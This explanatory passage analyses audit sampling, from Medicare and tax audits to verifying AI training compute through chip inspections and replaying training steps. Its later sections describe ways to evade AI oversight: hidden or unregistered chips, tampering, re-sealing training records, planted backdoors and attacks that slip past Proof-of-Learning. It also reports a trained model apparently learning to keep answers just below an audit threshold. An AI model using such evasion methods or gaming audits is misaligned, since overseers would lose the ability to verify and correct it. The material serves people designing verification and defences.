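On 16 November 2026, CMS again proposed extrapolation, starting with payment year 2018 and without the adjuster. The proposal essentially repeats the provisions that the court rejected, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Seeks to “CRUSH” Fraud, Waste, and Abuse in Federal Health Programs* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027. The Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026) reports that CMS has begun audits for 2018 to 2021, 2023 and 2024, and expects to start issuing findings for 2018 and 2019 by the end of 2026. Until then, the share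 of unsupported diagnoses in these samples remains unknown.

The proposal would also let CMS extrapolate from smaller samples of particular groups of members. This could lose CMS more money than it saves if CMS demands the lower end of its estimates. Suppose a contract has 50,000 members and the insurer has received $5,000 too much for one in ten of them, or $25 million in total. At a confidence factor of 1.645, CMS could demand an average of about $4 million from a sample of 35 members, $16 million from 200, and $21 million from 1,000. Increasing the sample from 200 to 1,000 adds about $6,000 to the demand per extra review. Smaller samples make sense only if the members in each group are similar enough to reduce the spread in overpayments.

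### Repayment without a penalty

Extrapolation alone does little to deter overbilling. In the clinic example, the insurer demands $154,000 of the $200,000 it overpaid, so a clinic that expected an audit every year would still keep $46,000.

For an audit to deter, being caught has to cost the claimant enough to outweigh the chance of getting away with it. Let G be the gain from a false claim and S the claimant's total loss if the auditor catches it, including any repayment. Let q be the chance of an audit and P its detection probability. A claimant who cares only about money stays honest if

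q × P × S > G

Tax offices charge penalties, but they audit few returns. If an office audits 1% of returns, catches every false return it audits, and charges the unpaid tax plus 20%, evading a dollar of tax costs 1.2 cents on average. By this calculation, nearly everyone would gain by cheating.

A Danish experiment helps explain why most people don't cheat on their taxes. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues worked with Denmark's tax office, which selected more than 40,000 taxpayers at random, audited half of them thoroughly without warning and left the rest alone. Taxpayers had hidden well under 1% of the income that employers and banks report directly to the office, but roughly 40% of the income that only they themselves report. A computer can check the first kind of income against the employer's or bank's figure, so detection is almost certain and costs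 very little.

The next year, the office sent some taxpayers letters saying they had either a 50% or a 100% chance of being audited. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to report more of the income that nobody else reports, and the 100% letters had a larger effect than the 50% letters. Neither the audits nor the letters changed how much people reported of the income that employers and banks also report. An office with a limited budget should therefore concentrate its audits on income that it cannot check by computer.

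### What a dollar of tax auditing brings in

*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) studied 710,000 in-person audits of American tax returns for 2010 to 2014. The audits themselves brought in just over $2 for each dollar spent. The return was $3.20 for taxpayers between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income, and $6.30 for the top 0.1%. Auditing richer people costs more, but the extra revenue is greater than the extra cost.

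Audited taxpayers also paid more tax in later years. The study used audits of randomly selected taxpayers to estimate that this extra revenue was at least three times what the original audit raised. With the later revenue included, an additional dollar spent on auditing brings in more than $12 from the top 10% of earners and $5 from the bottom half. This implies that audits in the bottom half raise at most about $1.25 per dollar at first, so an office that ignored later payments would consider them barely worthwhile.

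British evidence points to a smaller effect. In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) studied more than 53,000 random audits. Audited taxpayers reported more tax for at least five years afterwards, which brought in another 1.5 times what the audits had raised directly. Only taxpayers whose returns had contained errors changed their reporting, so auditing an accurate return produced no later revenue.

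Neither estimate includes people who are never audited but report honestly because they fear an audit, so both probably understate the total effect on revenue. But revenue is not itself a gain to the country, since taxpayers lose what the government collects.

### When the auditor and the claimant react to each other

The deterrence condition treats the audit rate as fixed, but an auditor may also adjust it in response to what claimants do. An audit is worthwhile if π × P × L is greater than C, where π is the share of claims that are false, L is the auditor's gain from catching a false claim, and C is the total cost of an audit. The auditor therefore stops checking if almost everybody is honest, which makes cheating profitable, and checks everyone if many people cheat, which makes it unprofitable.

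Game theorists call this an inspection game. Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour only when both are indifferent, which happens at

q = G / (P × S)

π = C / (P × L)

Suppose a taxpayer can evade $5,000 in tax but, if caught, must pay it plus a $20,000 fine. An audit costs $400 and detects evasion 80% of the time. The tax office counts only the recovered tax, not the fine, as its gain. It then audits 25% of returns, and 10% of taxpayers cheat. At that rate of cheating, audits on average bring in exactly what they cost.

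If a new law raises the taxpayer's loss to $50,000, the audit rate falls to 12.5%, but 10% of taxpayers still cheat. At the old audit rate, the higher penalty would deter everyone, so auditing would waste money. The office therefore reduces audits until cheating is worthwhile again.

The cheating rate falls only if audits become cheaper or more reliable, or if the office gains more from catching someone. If the office also counted fines as revenue, its gain would be $25,000 and only 2% of taxpayers would cheat. The higher penalty would then halve this to 1%.

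*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar game between an AI model that answers questions and another that decides whether to audit the answers. In this game, too, the share of honest answers depends only on the auditor's payoffs. The auditor is also penalised for challenging a correct answer. If the tax office counted the trouble that each audit causes an honest taxpayer as a $100 cost, cheating would rise from 10% to 12.2%. The researchers also show that the balance is generally unstable, so auditing and cheating may keep rising and falling without settling at these rates.

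### Announcing the audit rate in advance

The result changes if the office commits to an audit rate before taxpayers file. Suppose it announces that it will audit slightly more than 25% of returns at random, and taxpayers believe it. Cheating then loses money on average, so a taxpayer who cares only about money will not cheat. The table shows what happens with 10,000 returns.

| | Office decides after seeing the returns | Office commits in advance |
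|---|---|---|
| Audits | 2,500 | Just over 2,500 |
| False returns | 1,000 | 0 |
| False returns caught | 200 | 0 |
| Cost of audits | $1 million | $1 million |
| Tax never recovered | $4 million | $0 |
| Total loss | $5 million | $1 million |
| Cost per false return caught | $5,000 | None caught |

The office does almost the same number of audits in both cases, but committing in advance saves $4 million. Cost per error found makes the better policy look worse, because an audit that deters all cheating finds nothing. A finance ministry that judged the office by this figure would cut the office's budget, and cheating would return. A better measure is how many false claims people would make without the audits. An office can estimate this by varying the audit rate at random between groups, as the Danish letters varied the threatened rate.

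Even a well-designed audit finds some errors, because people make honest mistakes and some cheats misjudge their chances. But most audits find nothing, which makes it hard for the office to keep its promise to audit. The office can make the promise more believable by publishing the audit rate and drawing the returns in public, as election officials do with ballots.

An office that commits in advance does benefit from a higher penalty. If the taxpayer's loss is $50,000, an audit rate just above 12.5% is enough, and the cost falls to about $500,000. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove that higher penalties or cheaper audits never hurt an auditor who commits in advance. Their proof covers claimants who can exaggerate by different amounts and assumes these claimants settle on the pattern of cheating that is worst for the auditor.

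Whether larger claims need more audits depends on the form of the penalty. Das and colleagues cite Virginia, where a driver who evades a toll owes the toll plus a fee of up to $100. If the fee is $100 and every check detects evasion, checking just under 5% of trips is enough to deter evasion of a $5 toll, but a $50 toll requires checking 33%. China's fines for unlicensed exports are five to ten times the turnover involved. If the exporter's gain is the whole turnover, an audit rate of 10% to 20% is enough for exports of any size.

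### Rare severe audits and frequent mild ones

The deterrence condition depends only on the product of the audit rate, the detection probability and the claimant's loss. Imposing a fine costs much less than carrying out an audit, so in theory the cheapest policy combines very few audits with enormous fines. This argument, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime, fails when claimants cannot pay the fine. A company worth $10 million loses no more from a $1 billion fine than from a $10 million one.

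In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared rare severe audits with frequent mild ones while training a small language model. An automatic scorer rated the model's answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely, even when the scorer had rewarded confident but invented details. In the audited runs, a more accurate pair of scorers rated a random share of the answers, and their rating replaced the first scorer's. An audited answer lost further points if the first scorer had overrated it by more than a set amount.

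The researchers paired audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20% with fine multipliers of 50, 20 and 5, so the rate times the multiplier was always 1. They then had two other AI models compare the trained model's answers with its answers from before this stage of training.

| Audit rate | Fine multiplier | Approximate number of audits | Share of comparisons won | Gain per 1,000 audits, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
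| None | None | 0 | 66.6% | None |
| 2% | 50 | 6,100 | 67.2% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 20 | 15,400 | About 70.8% | 0.3 |
| 20% | 5 | 61,400 | 71.4% | 0.1 |

The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, with a 95% range of 1.6 to 6.5. But the comparison held the expected fine constant and let the cost of auditing vary. Raising the audit rate from 5% to 20% required about 46,000 more audits and added about 0.6 points. If audits are expensive, the middle of the three rates looks like the best value.

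The researchers also tried auditing answers on which two scorers disagreed by more than a fixed threshold. This produced the highest win rate of any partial audit, 73.1%. However, 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% under random audits. This may mean the model was learning to avoid the audits, though the difference could be due to chance.

These results provide little evidence about how companies would behave. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the advantage of frequent audits to the training method, in which a few huge fines can dominate an update to the model. A company can read the schedule of fines before it decides whether to cheat, but the model changes only in response to the scores its answers receive. The audit experiments also used only one model, with under 2 billion parameters, and three training runs at each of these audit rates.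 Wang and colleagues make no claim about real regulators.

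## Inspecting a sample of chips to check declared computing use

Denmark's tax office can check the salary on a tax return against the employer's figure. AI regulators seldom have a second source for what a developer declares about training. In a training run, thousands of chips adjust the numbers inside a model, called its parameters, until the model performs well. Regulators measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, or FLOP.

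### What developers declare

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching that threshold, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the model's risks, and so has a reason to underreport the computing used in training.

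California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold.

These laws use computing as a rough proxy for what a model can do, because a developer can estimate the computing before the model exists. The proxy may get worse, because models behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks in future, according to the California Legislature's findings in *California SB 53* (2025).

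The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any estimate that is accurate to within 30%. A developer's estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore be acceptable even if the true figure were 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. An auditor who finds a 20% discrepancy has not shown that the claim is false, but one who finds a run that the developer left out altogether may have.

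### The cheap first check

An auditor can estimate the size of a declared run by multiplying four numbers:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose a developer declares that it used 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second at its peak, so the declared use comes to about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

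The auditor can check this estimate against the model itself. For many language models, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens would need 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which agrees with the first estimate. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the EU, discusses the limits of both methods and notes that compute is harder to estimate for models with complex designs.

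Inspectors can also check declared computing use against electricity bills. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100, so the 90-day run should have used roughly 240 gigawatt-hours.

All this takes little effort, because the auditor needs only invoices, bills and a few technical records. But it tests only the run the developer declared. At 40% utilisation, 1.7 million H100s could do about 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. A 1% error in accounting for that total could hide two runs of 10^26 FLOP. Much of the total goes on answering users' questions, and an auditor can't tell from an electricity bill whether a chip was used to answer questions or to train a model.

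### How chip inspections would work

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed inspecting a random sample of chips to check that no undeclared large run took place. The claimant is the chips' owner and the unit is a chip. A chip is bad if it holds a trace of a forbidden run.

The system would work in five steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses the work and copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. It stores a hash, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the copied numbers but matches only them.
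2. The owner keeps the copy, along with a record of the data, settings and intermediate results of every training run.
3. Inspectors draw serial numbers at random from a register of all chips.
4. They examine each chip drawn, either at the data centre or at a neutral site. They confirm the serial number, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. The owner produces a training record to explain each hash, and inspectors test whether the record is genuine by re-running parts of it.

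The pauses have to be random, since an owner who knew the schedule could swap in a harmless model beforehand. The owner must also keep records of small runs, because inspectors can't tell the size of a run from a fragment of it. An owner who cannot explain a hash comes under suspicion.

One trace from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, just as the first bad unit was enough to settle the $1 million example.

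### How many chips to inspect

Let N be the number of chips and n the number inspected in each monitoring period of M days. With P as the detection probability, Shavit's formula is

n = [ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − d)] × M / T

d = [H / (a × T × N)] × [1 − e^(−w × M)]

H is the size of the forbidden run in FLOP, T is its length in days, and a is the number of operations a chip can do in a day. The run therefore needs H / (a × T) chips, and dividing that by N gives their share of the stock. The second bracket is the chance that a chip in the run recorded at least one trace during the period, where w is the average number of traces per day. Multiplying the two gives d, the share of bad chips.

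The first equation is the ordinary detection formula solved for the sample size. The factor M / T appears because a run of T days spans T / M monitoring periods, and inspectors take a new sample in each.

Shavit gives the example of a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP hidden among 100,000 H100s. At 10^15 operations per second, an H100 does 8.64 × 10^19 operations in a day, so 314 chips, or 0.31% of the stock, could finish the run in a year. If a chip records a trace every ten days on average and inspectors come every 30 days, about 95% of the chips in the run will hold a trace of it, so d, the share of all chips that hold such a trace, is 0.298%. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors need to make 771 chip inspections a year, or about 63 in each 30-day period.

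| Size of run in FLOP | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.56 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

When d is small, the number of inspections a year is about 2.4 times the number of forbidden runs that the whole stock could complete in a year. The 100,000 H100s could complete 319 such runs, and 2.4 × 319 is close to 771. A run ten times as large uses ten times as many chips, so finding one takes a tenth as many inspections.

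A larger stock of chips requires more inspections. A training run needs a fixed amount of computing however many other chips exist, so every chip added elsewhere makes its traces rarer. The hotel did not need a larger sample for a larger delivery because the share of bad boxes stayed the same. If one faster chip replaces every three old ones, the number of chips in the stock and the number the run needs fall by the same proportion, so the number of inspections stays the same.

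Shavit also checks whether an owner could avoid detection by changing the number of chips and the length of the run. Using fewer chips for longer reduces the detection probability by less than 5%, even if the run takes 100 times as long, because each chip goes through more rounds of sampling. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, because it spreads the same number of traces over more chips.

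However, this guarantee doesn't ensure that inspectors catch a run before it passes the legal limit. Traces from the part of a run below the limit don't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped there, so H must be the computing done beyond the limit. If the limit and H are both 10^25 FLOP, inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. They may find the trace as late as a month after the run ends, by which time the owner could have copied the model. To catch a run before it reaches the limit, inspectors have to set H at a fraction of the limit, and halving H doubles the number of inspections.

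### An illustrative budget

Shavit estimates that monitoring chips worldwide would take about 232,000 inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10^25 FLOP. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

He doesn't give a cost, so the prices here are assumptions. If an inspector costs $200,000 a year, including travel and support, that comes to $200 per chip. If each inspection also takes an eight-chip server out of use for two days, and each chip would have earned $3 an hour, the owner loses about $1,150 per inspection.

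| Item | Cost per inspection | Cost of 232,000 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | $200 | $46 million |
| Servers out of use | $1,150 | $267 million |
| Total | $1,350 | $313 million |

On these assumptions, the owners would bear about 85% of the cost. Inspecting chips in the data centre would save much of it, but some owners would rather send a server away than let inspectors in. Inspectors would learn little more from checking all eight chips in the server than from checking one, because the chips have probably been working on the same run. Douglas County had the same problem when it drew its ballots in stacks of 100.

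The budget leaves out the fixed cost of the register, the software in the chips and the computers for testing training records. Nobody has built these at the scale required, so their cost is unknown.

### The same calculation with current numbers

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was operating at the end of 2025. The total grows about 3.3-fold each year, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). At that rate, it would reach about 53 million by the end of 2026, and during that year it would have passed the 10 million fast chips Shavit assumed, which equal 30 million H100s.

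The table gives the number of inspections needed each year for a 90% chance of detection. The costs assume $1,350 per inspection.

| Size of run in FLOP | Inspections, 16 million H100s | Cost | Inspections, 53 million H100s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.2 million | $1.7 billion | 4.0 million | $5.4 billion |
| 10^25 | 122,000 | $165 million | 403,000 | $545 million |
| 10^26 | 12,200 | $17 million | 40,300 | $54 million |
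| 3 × 10^26 | 4,100 | $6 million | 13,400 | $18 million |

For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the number of inspectors rises from 122 to 403 in a year. For a run of 3 × 10^26, about the size of the 90-day run in the first check, it rises from 4 to 13.

These figures assume that chips always work at full speed. At 40% utilisation, a run needs 2.5 times as many chips, which cuts the number of inspections needed by 60%. But an H100 can do about twice as many operations per second at lower numerical precision, and the EU counts those operations equally. Together, the two corrections reduce the number of inspections by about 20%.

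The choice of threshold therefore affects the number of inspectors needed far more than any of these details. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international agreements on AI. Four of them would ban training above a threshold, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At the end of 2025, enforcing the 10^24 ban by inspecting a sample of chips would have taken about 1,200 inspectors, and enforcing the 10^27 ban would have taken one or two.

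Auditing a single company is much cheaper. For a stock of chips the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, about 1,300 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of finding a run of 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of about $1.8 million. But several companies could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, and a government could order them to. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from the whole world's stock, which requires the larger numbers in the table.

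Under the stopping rule, 90% is the right target for 16 million H100s and a run of 10^25 FLOP if π × L is about $720 million a year. An example is a 1% chance each year of a forbidden run that would do $72 billion of harm. Both the chance and the harm are guesses, and L may be small if copies of the model have already spread by the time inspectors find the trace.

### Chips that are not on the register

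An inspector can sample only chips that are on the register, so sampling cannot detect a run that uses only unregistered chips, however large the sample.

Epoch AI counted chip sales equivalent to 20.2 million H100s and could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Working from these figures, Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a research and campaign group, think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

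A forbidden run needs far fewer chips than that. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could do slightly more than 10^26 FLOP in a year, and 1,000 could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which is unusual on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a satellite image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go unnoticed if its owner is trying to hide it.

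Owners can also link small sites over a network. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres too. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten also think new chips are much easier to control than hidden ones, because very few companies can make chips.

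Tracking new chips does not cover those already sold, which could still be used for a forbidden run even once they are a small share of the total. If the total stock grows 3.3-fold a year, chips from the end of 2025 would make up only 9% of it two years later. But the computing needed for a forbidden run does not grow with the total. If 1% of the 2025 stock, or 160,000 H100s, stayed off the register, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under three weeks.

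### When more inspections add nothing

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split verification into four tasks. Inspectors must check that the owner describes its declared runs correctly, that the models have the required properties, that known data centres have no unexplained computing, and that there are no hidden data centres. An owner who wants to avoid being caught will cheat where detection is least likely, so the whole system is only as likely to detect cheating as its weakest check.

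Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of finding a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP on registered chips but only a 30% chance of finding one on hidden chips. With 16 million H100s registered, they carry out 122,000 inspections a year, which cost $165 million. Doubling the inspections would raise the chance of finding a run on registered chips to 99% and cost another $165 million. An owner already planning to use hidden chips would still face a 30% chance of being caught.

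The inspectors could carry out far fewer inspections. About 19,000, costing $26 million, would give a 30% chance of detection on registered chips. Spending the remaining $139 million on more inspections gains nothing while hidden chips are so hard to find. If the inspectors spent some of it on a whistleblower programme with a separate 50% chance of exposing a hidden site, the chance of detecting one would rise from 30% to 65%. Matching that on registered chips would take about 56,000 inspections, costing $75 million.

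Three limits to this argument justify inspecting somewhat more than 19,000 chips, but nowhere near 244,000. Baker and colleagues note that an owner could combine small violations, such as doing half of a run on hidden chips and half in unexplained time on registered ones. Hiding a data centre also costs money and requires its staff to keep quiet, so an owner may prefer a route where detection is somewhat more likely. Finally, the owner may not know which part is weakest.

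The same reasoning applies to chips that the system exempts. Shavit acknowledges that there is no simple way to tell whether a chip is training a model or doing other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and he expects some chips to remain exempt until there is. If exempt chips made up 5% of the stock at the end of 2025, their owners would have the equivalent of 800,000 H100s that they could use without inspection and without hiding them.

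### Missing hardware and trade secrets

The sample-size formula assumes that an inspected chip has recorded its work accurately. When Shavit wrote, many of the chips already sold lacked the security features this requires, and it might not be possible to add them. Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can also defeat its protections, so Shavit relies on inspectors noticing the damage afterwards. If inspectors recognised the damage only half the time, and the owner tampered with every chip in the run, they would have to inspect twice as many chips.

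The older chips make up a shrinking share of sales. Nvidia's newer B300 brings in most of the company's AI revenue and the older H100 less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If manufacturers add security features to a new design, those features could therefore reach a large share of the stock within a few years.

Baker and colleagues suggest putting separate devices around the chips instead. Network taps would intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors would measure things like power use. Engineers could fit some versions to existing data centres. Rival governments could jointly inspect the design of these devices more easily than the design of a chip from a supplier that one of them distrusts.

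Owners also have secrets to protect. A training record contains a company's data, methods and finished model, which may be worth far more than the fine for breaking a rule. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors see only hashes. The owner loads the real files into a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster reports only whether the checks passed. Scher and Thiergart call such shared computers "a tall order".

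Keeping these records could cost more than the inspections. The 90-day run on 100,000 chips would cost about $650 million at $3 per chip-hour. If the pauses, storage and re-running added 1%, they would cost $6.5 million for this run alone, over three times the yearly cost of inspecting the single company's chips for runs of 10^26 FLOP. At 20%, they would cost $130 million. Shavit gives 1% as an example of an overhead that companies would find easier to accept, and 20% as one they would find harder.

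False alarms would add to the inspectors' work. If one in 1,000 chips used as declared had a faulty log or a damaged seal, 122,000 inspections a year would produce about 122 false alarms. Each would need a careful second look and might involve a rival government.

### How soon it could work

These researchers agree that most of the technology is unfinished but differ on how much that matters. Shavit described his scheme as a high-level design and listed the problems still to solve. The hardest is detecting a false training record when the owner knows the true one and is willing to spend more on faking a record than the original run cost.

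Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are more hopeful about the near term. They think most of the methods need years of research, but that governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do it very soon. Inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for missing technology by counting chips, installing cameras and limiting connections between groups of chips. This requires governments to accept foreign inspectors in their data centres. They also estimate that engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

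Baker and colleagues are more cautious about devices, and expect that owners could get around the on-chip and off-chip methods until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work could start with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The working paper recommends combining several methods that could each verify compliance separately, so that one failure does not defeat the whole system.

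Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls on known and newly made chips to be sufficient, since a government can cut the power to a registered data centre if all other checks fail. They are much less confident about finding hidden chips, and less still as better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Delay also makes sampling harder. If the stock of chips keeps growing at its recent rate, an inspection system that takes two years to build would need about 1.3 million inspections a year to find a run of 10^25 FLOP, 11 times the number needed at the end of 2025.

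## Re-running a sample of training steps

Shavit's inspectors confirm that a training record is genuine by re-running parts of the training, which is called replay. A company that pays a provider to train a model can check the work in the same way. The provider is the claimant, and it claims that it trained the model as agreed, with the right data and settings. The unit is a training step.

A provider might skip some of the training to save money, or plant a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. The finished model can look fine in either case.

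### From a training step to a sealed record

In a training step, the chips run a batch of examples through the model and calculate the loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. They then calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter, and make the adjustment. The next step starts from the adjusted model.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything needed to continue training from a given step. It includes the parameters, running averages of past gradients, the position in the data, the planned size of later adjustments and the state of the random number generator. If the provider leaves any of these out, re-running a step can give a different result even if the provider reported it honestly.

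Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, set out a protocol for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a client's own data:

1. The client and the provider agree on the starting model, the data, the settings and the rule for drawing steps.
2. At each step, the provider records the loss, the size of the adjustment, and hashes of the batch and of the model before and after. It also saves a checkpoint every few steps.
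3. Each record contains a hash of the one before, so a change to any record changes every later hash. After the last step, the provider sends over the final hash, which seals the whole record.
4. The auditor draws steps at random.
5. For each step drawn, the provider hands over the nearest earlier checkpoint and the batches used since. The auditor restores the checkpoint, replays the steps up to the one drawn, and compares the results with the sealed records.

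The seal stops the provider from changing the records later, but it does not make them true, so the auditor still has to replay a false step to expose it. Replaying later steps may reveal nothing, because the provider can carry them out correctly from the wrong starting point.

### Why the draw comes after the seal

As in an election audit, the draw comes last so that nobody can cheat only on the items left out of the sample.

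The provider must also be limited to one sealed record and one random draw. If five steps in 100 are false and the auditor replays 37, the provider escapes detection about 9% of the time. If it could seal a new record after each unlucky draw, for up to ten draws, it would escape about 62% of the time. The protocol therefore takes its random numbers from a public source that publishes them after the client has acknowledged the seal. The version that Xia and colleagues tested instead generated them on the auditor's computer.

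Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, recommend checking nothing until training has finished. An auditor who starts earlier may reveal how often they check and which parts of the run they check most, and the provider can then cheat where checks seem less likely.

### How many steps to replay

The ordinary detection formula applies, with false steps as the bad units. To have a 90% chance of drawing at least one false step from a 100-step run, the auditor must draw 37 steps if the run contains five false steps and 20 if it contains ten. In longer runs, the required sample size depends on whether the number of false steps grows with the run.

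| Steps in the run | Sample if 1% of steps are false | Sample if one step is false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 205 | 900 |
| 100,000 | 229 | 90,000 |

If 1% of the steps are false, re-running about 230 randomly chosen steps gives a 90% chance of catching at least one, however long the run is. Sampling is therefore good at catching a provider who skips work to save money, because skipping 1% of the steps saves only about 1% of the cost, and a provider who wants to save a worthwhile amount has to falsify many steps.

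Sabotage can take far fewer steps. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor. If they all fall in one step, the auditor, like Baudin's buyer, is looking for a single defect, and the chance of finding it rises only in proportion to the number of steps checked.

There are two partial remedies. First, the auditor replays the steps between the checkpoint and the sampled step, and may find a false one among them. Xia and colleagues calculate that, in a 200-step run with five skipped adjustments, a random sample of ten steps has a 23% chance of including a skipped adjustment and a 55% chance of making the auditor replay one. Second, the auditor can check the training data separately. In Jin and colleagues' set-up, an attack that used 1,401 poisoned examples would affect at least 22 of the recorded blocks that receive data. Checking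 a random 10% of all the blocks that receive data would therefore catch the attack about 90% of the time.

### Exact and approximate matches

Honest replays can differ because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. Chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chips add them in different orders.

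One response is to accept results that are close enough. Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, did this. The trainer saved intermediate states, and the auditor replayed parts of the run, starting with the largest adjustments, and measured how far the results were from the saved ones. Xia and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Fang and colleagues, *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think*, when they warn that a cheat can make small changes that each stay within the tolerance but add up.

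Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, also designed an attack that Proof-of-Learning failed to detect, even when it checked every step separately. Their alternative still allows a tolerance, but it compares gradients instead of parameters and looks at the whole spread of differences instead of a single distance. A large change to a few parameters can go unnoticed in a single distance.

The other response is to make the provider's chips add in a fixed order, so that an honest replay matches exactly. Any difference then means the record is wrong or somebody made a mistake setting up the replay. Xia and colleagues took this approach and reproduced all 2,100 steps they replayed on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The auditor had to use the same type of chip and the same software as the provider.

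### A test on a model with 7 billion parameters

Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and saved a checkpoint every five. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Before training, they planted a false loss at step 19, a false adjustment size at step 35 and a skipped adjustment at step 51.

After the seal, the auditing program drew ten steps. It accepted the first seven and rejected step 35, where the recorded adjustment was zero but the replay produced 0.085. It then stopped, after replaying 34 steps. The other two false records also failed when the researchers checked them deliberately, and an honest step passed.

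This shows that the whole procedure can work on a real model, but one draw is little evidence of how often it would succeed. A purely random sample of ten would have included at least one of the three false records only 27% of the time. The audit was also slow relative to training, taking about 145 seconds compared with 363, even though it stopped before the last two steps in the sample.

### Letting training signals choose the steps

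The sample of ten steps in that test was weighted toward unusual ones. The program scored every step by how unusual its change in loss and its adjustment size were, with a small extra term for its place in the data. It drew eight steps from the highest-scoring 15% and the other two from all the remaining steps.

Whether this helps depends on the type of cheating. In three 200-step runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, the priority group included 9 of 15 steps with a learning rate four times too high, but only 1 of 15 skipped adjustments. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters, so a false one tends to show in the signals.

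Xia and colleagues then measured how this affects the time an audit takes, using 100-step runs of a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each type of cheating, they calculated the smallest sample with at least a 90% chance of including a false step. They timed audits of those sizes on an honest run, so that no audit would end early by finding a false step.

| False steps | Number in priority group | Random sample | Guided sample | Random audit | Guided audit | Change in time |
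|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with the wrong learning rate | 2 | 37 | 12 | 265 seconds | 135 seconds | −49% |
| 10 with the wrong learning rate | 5 | 20 | 6 | 189 seconds | 63 seconds | −67% |
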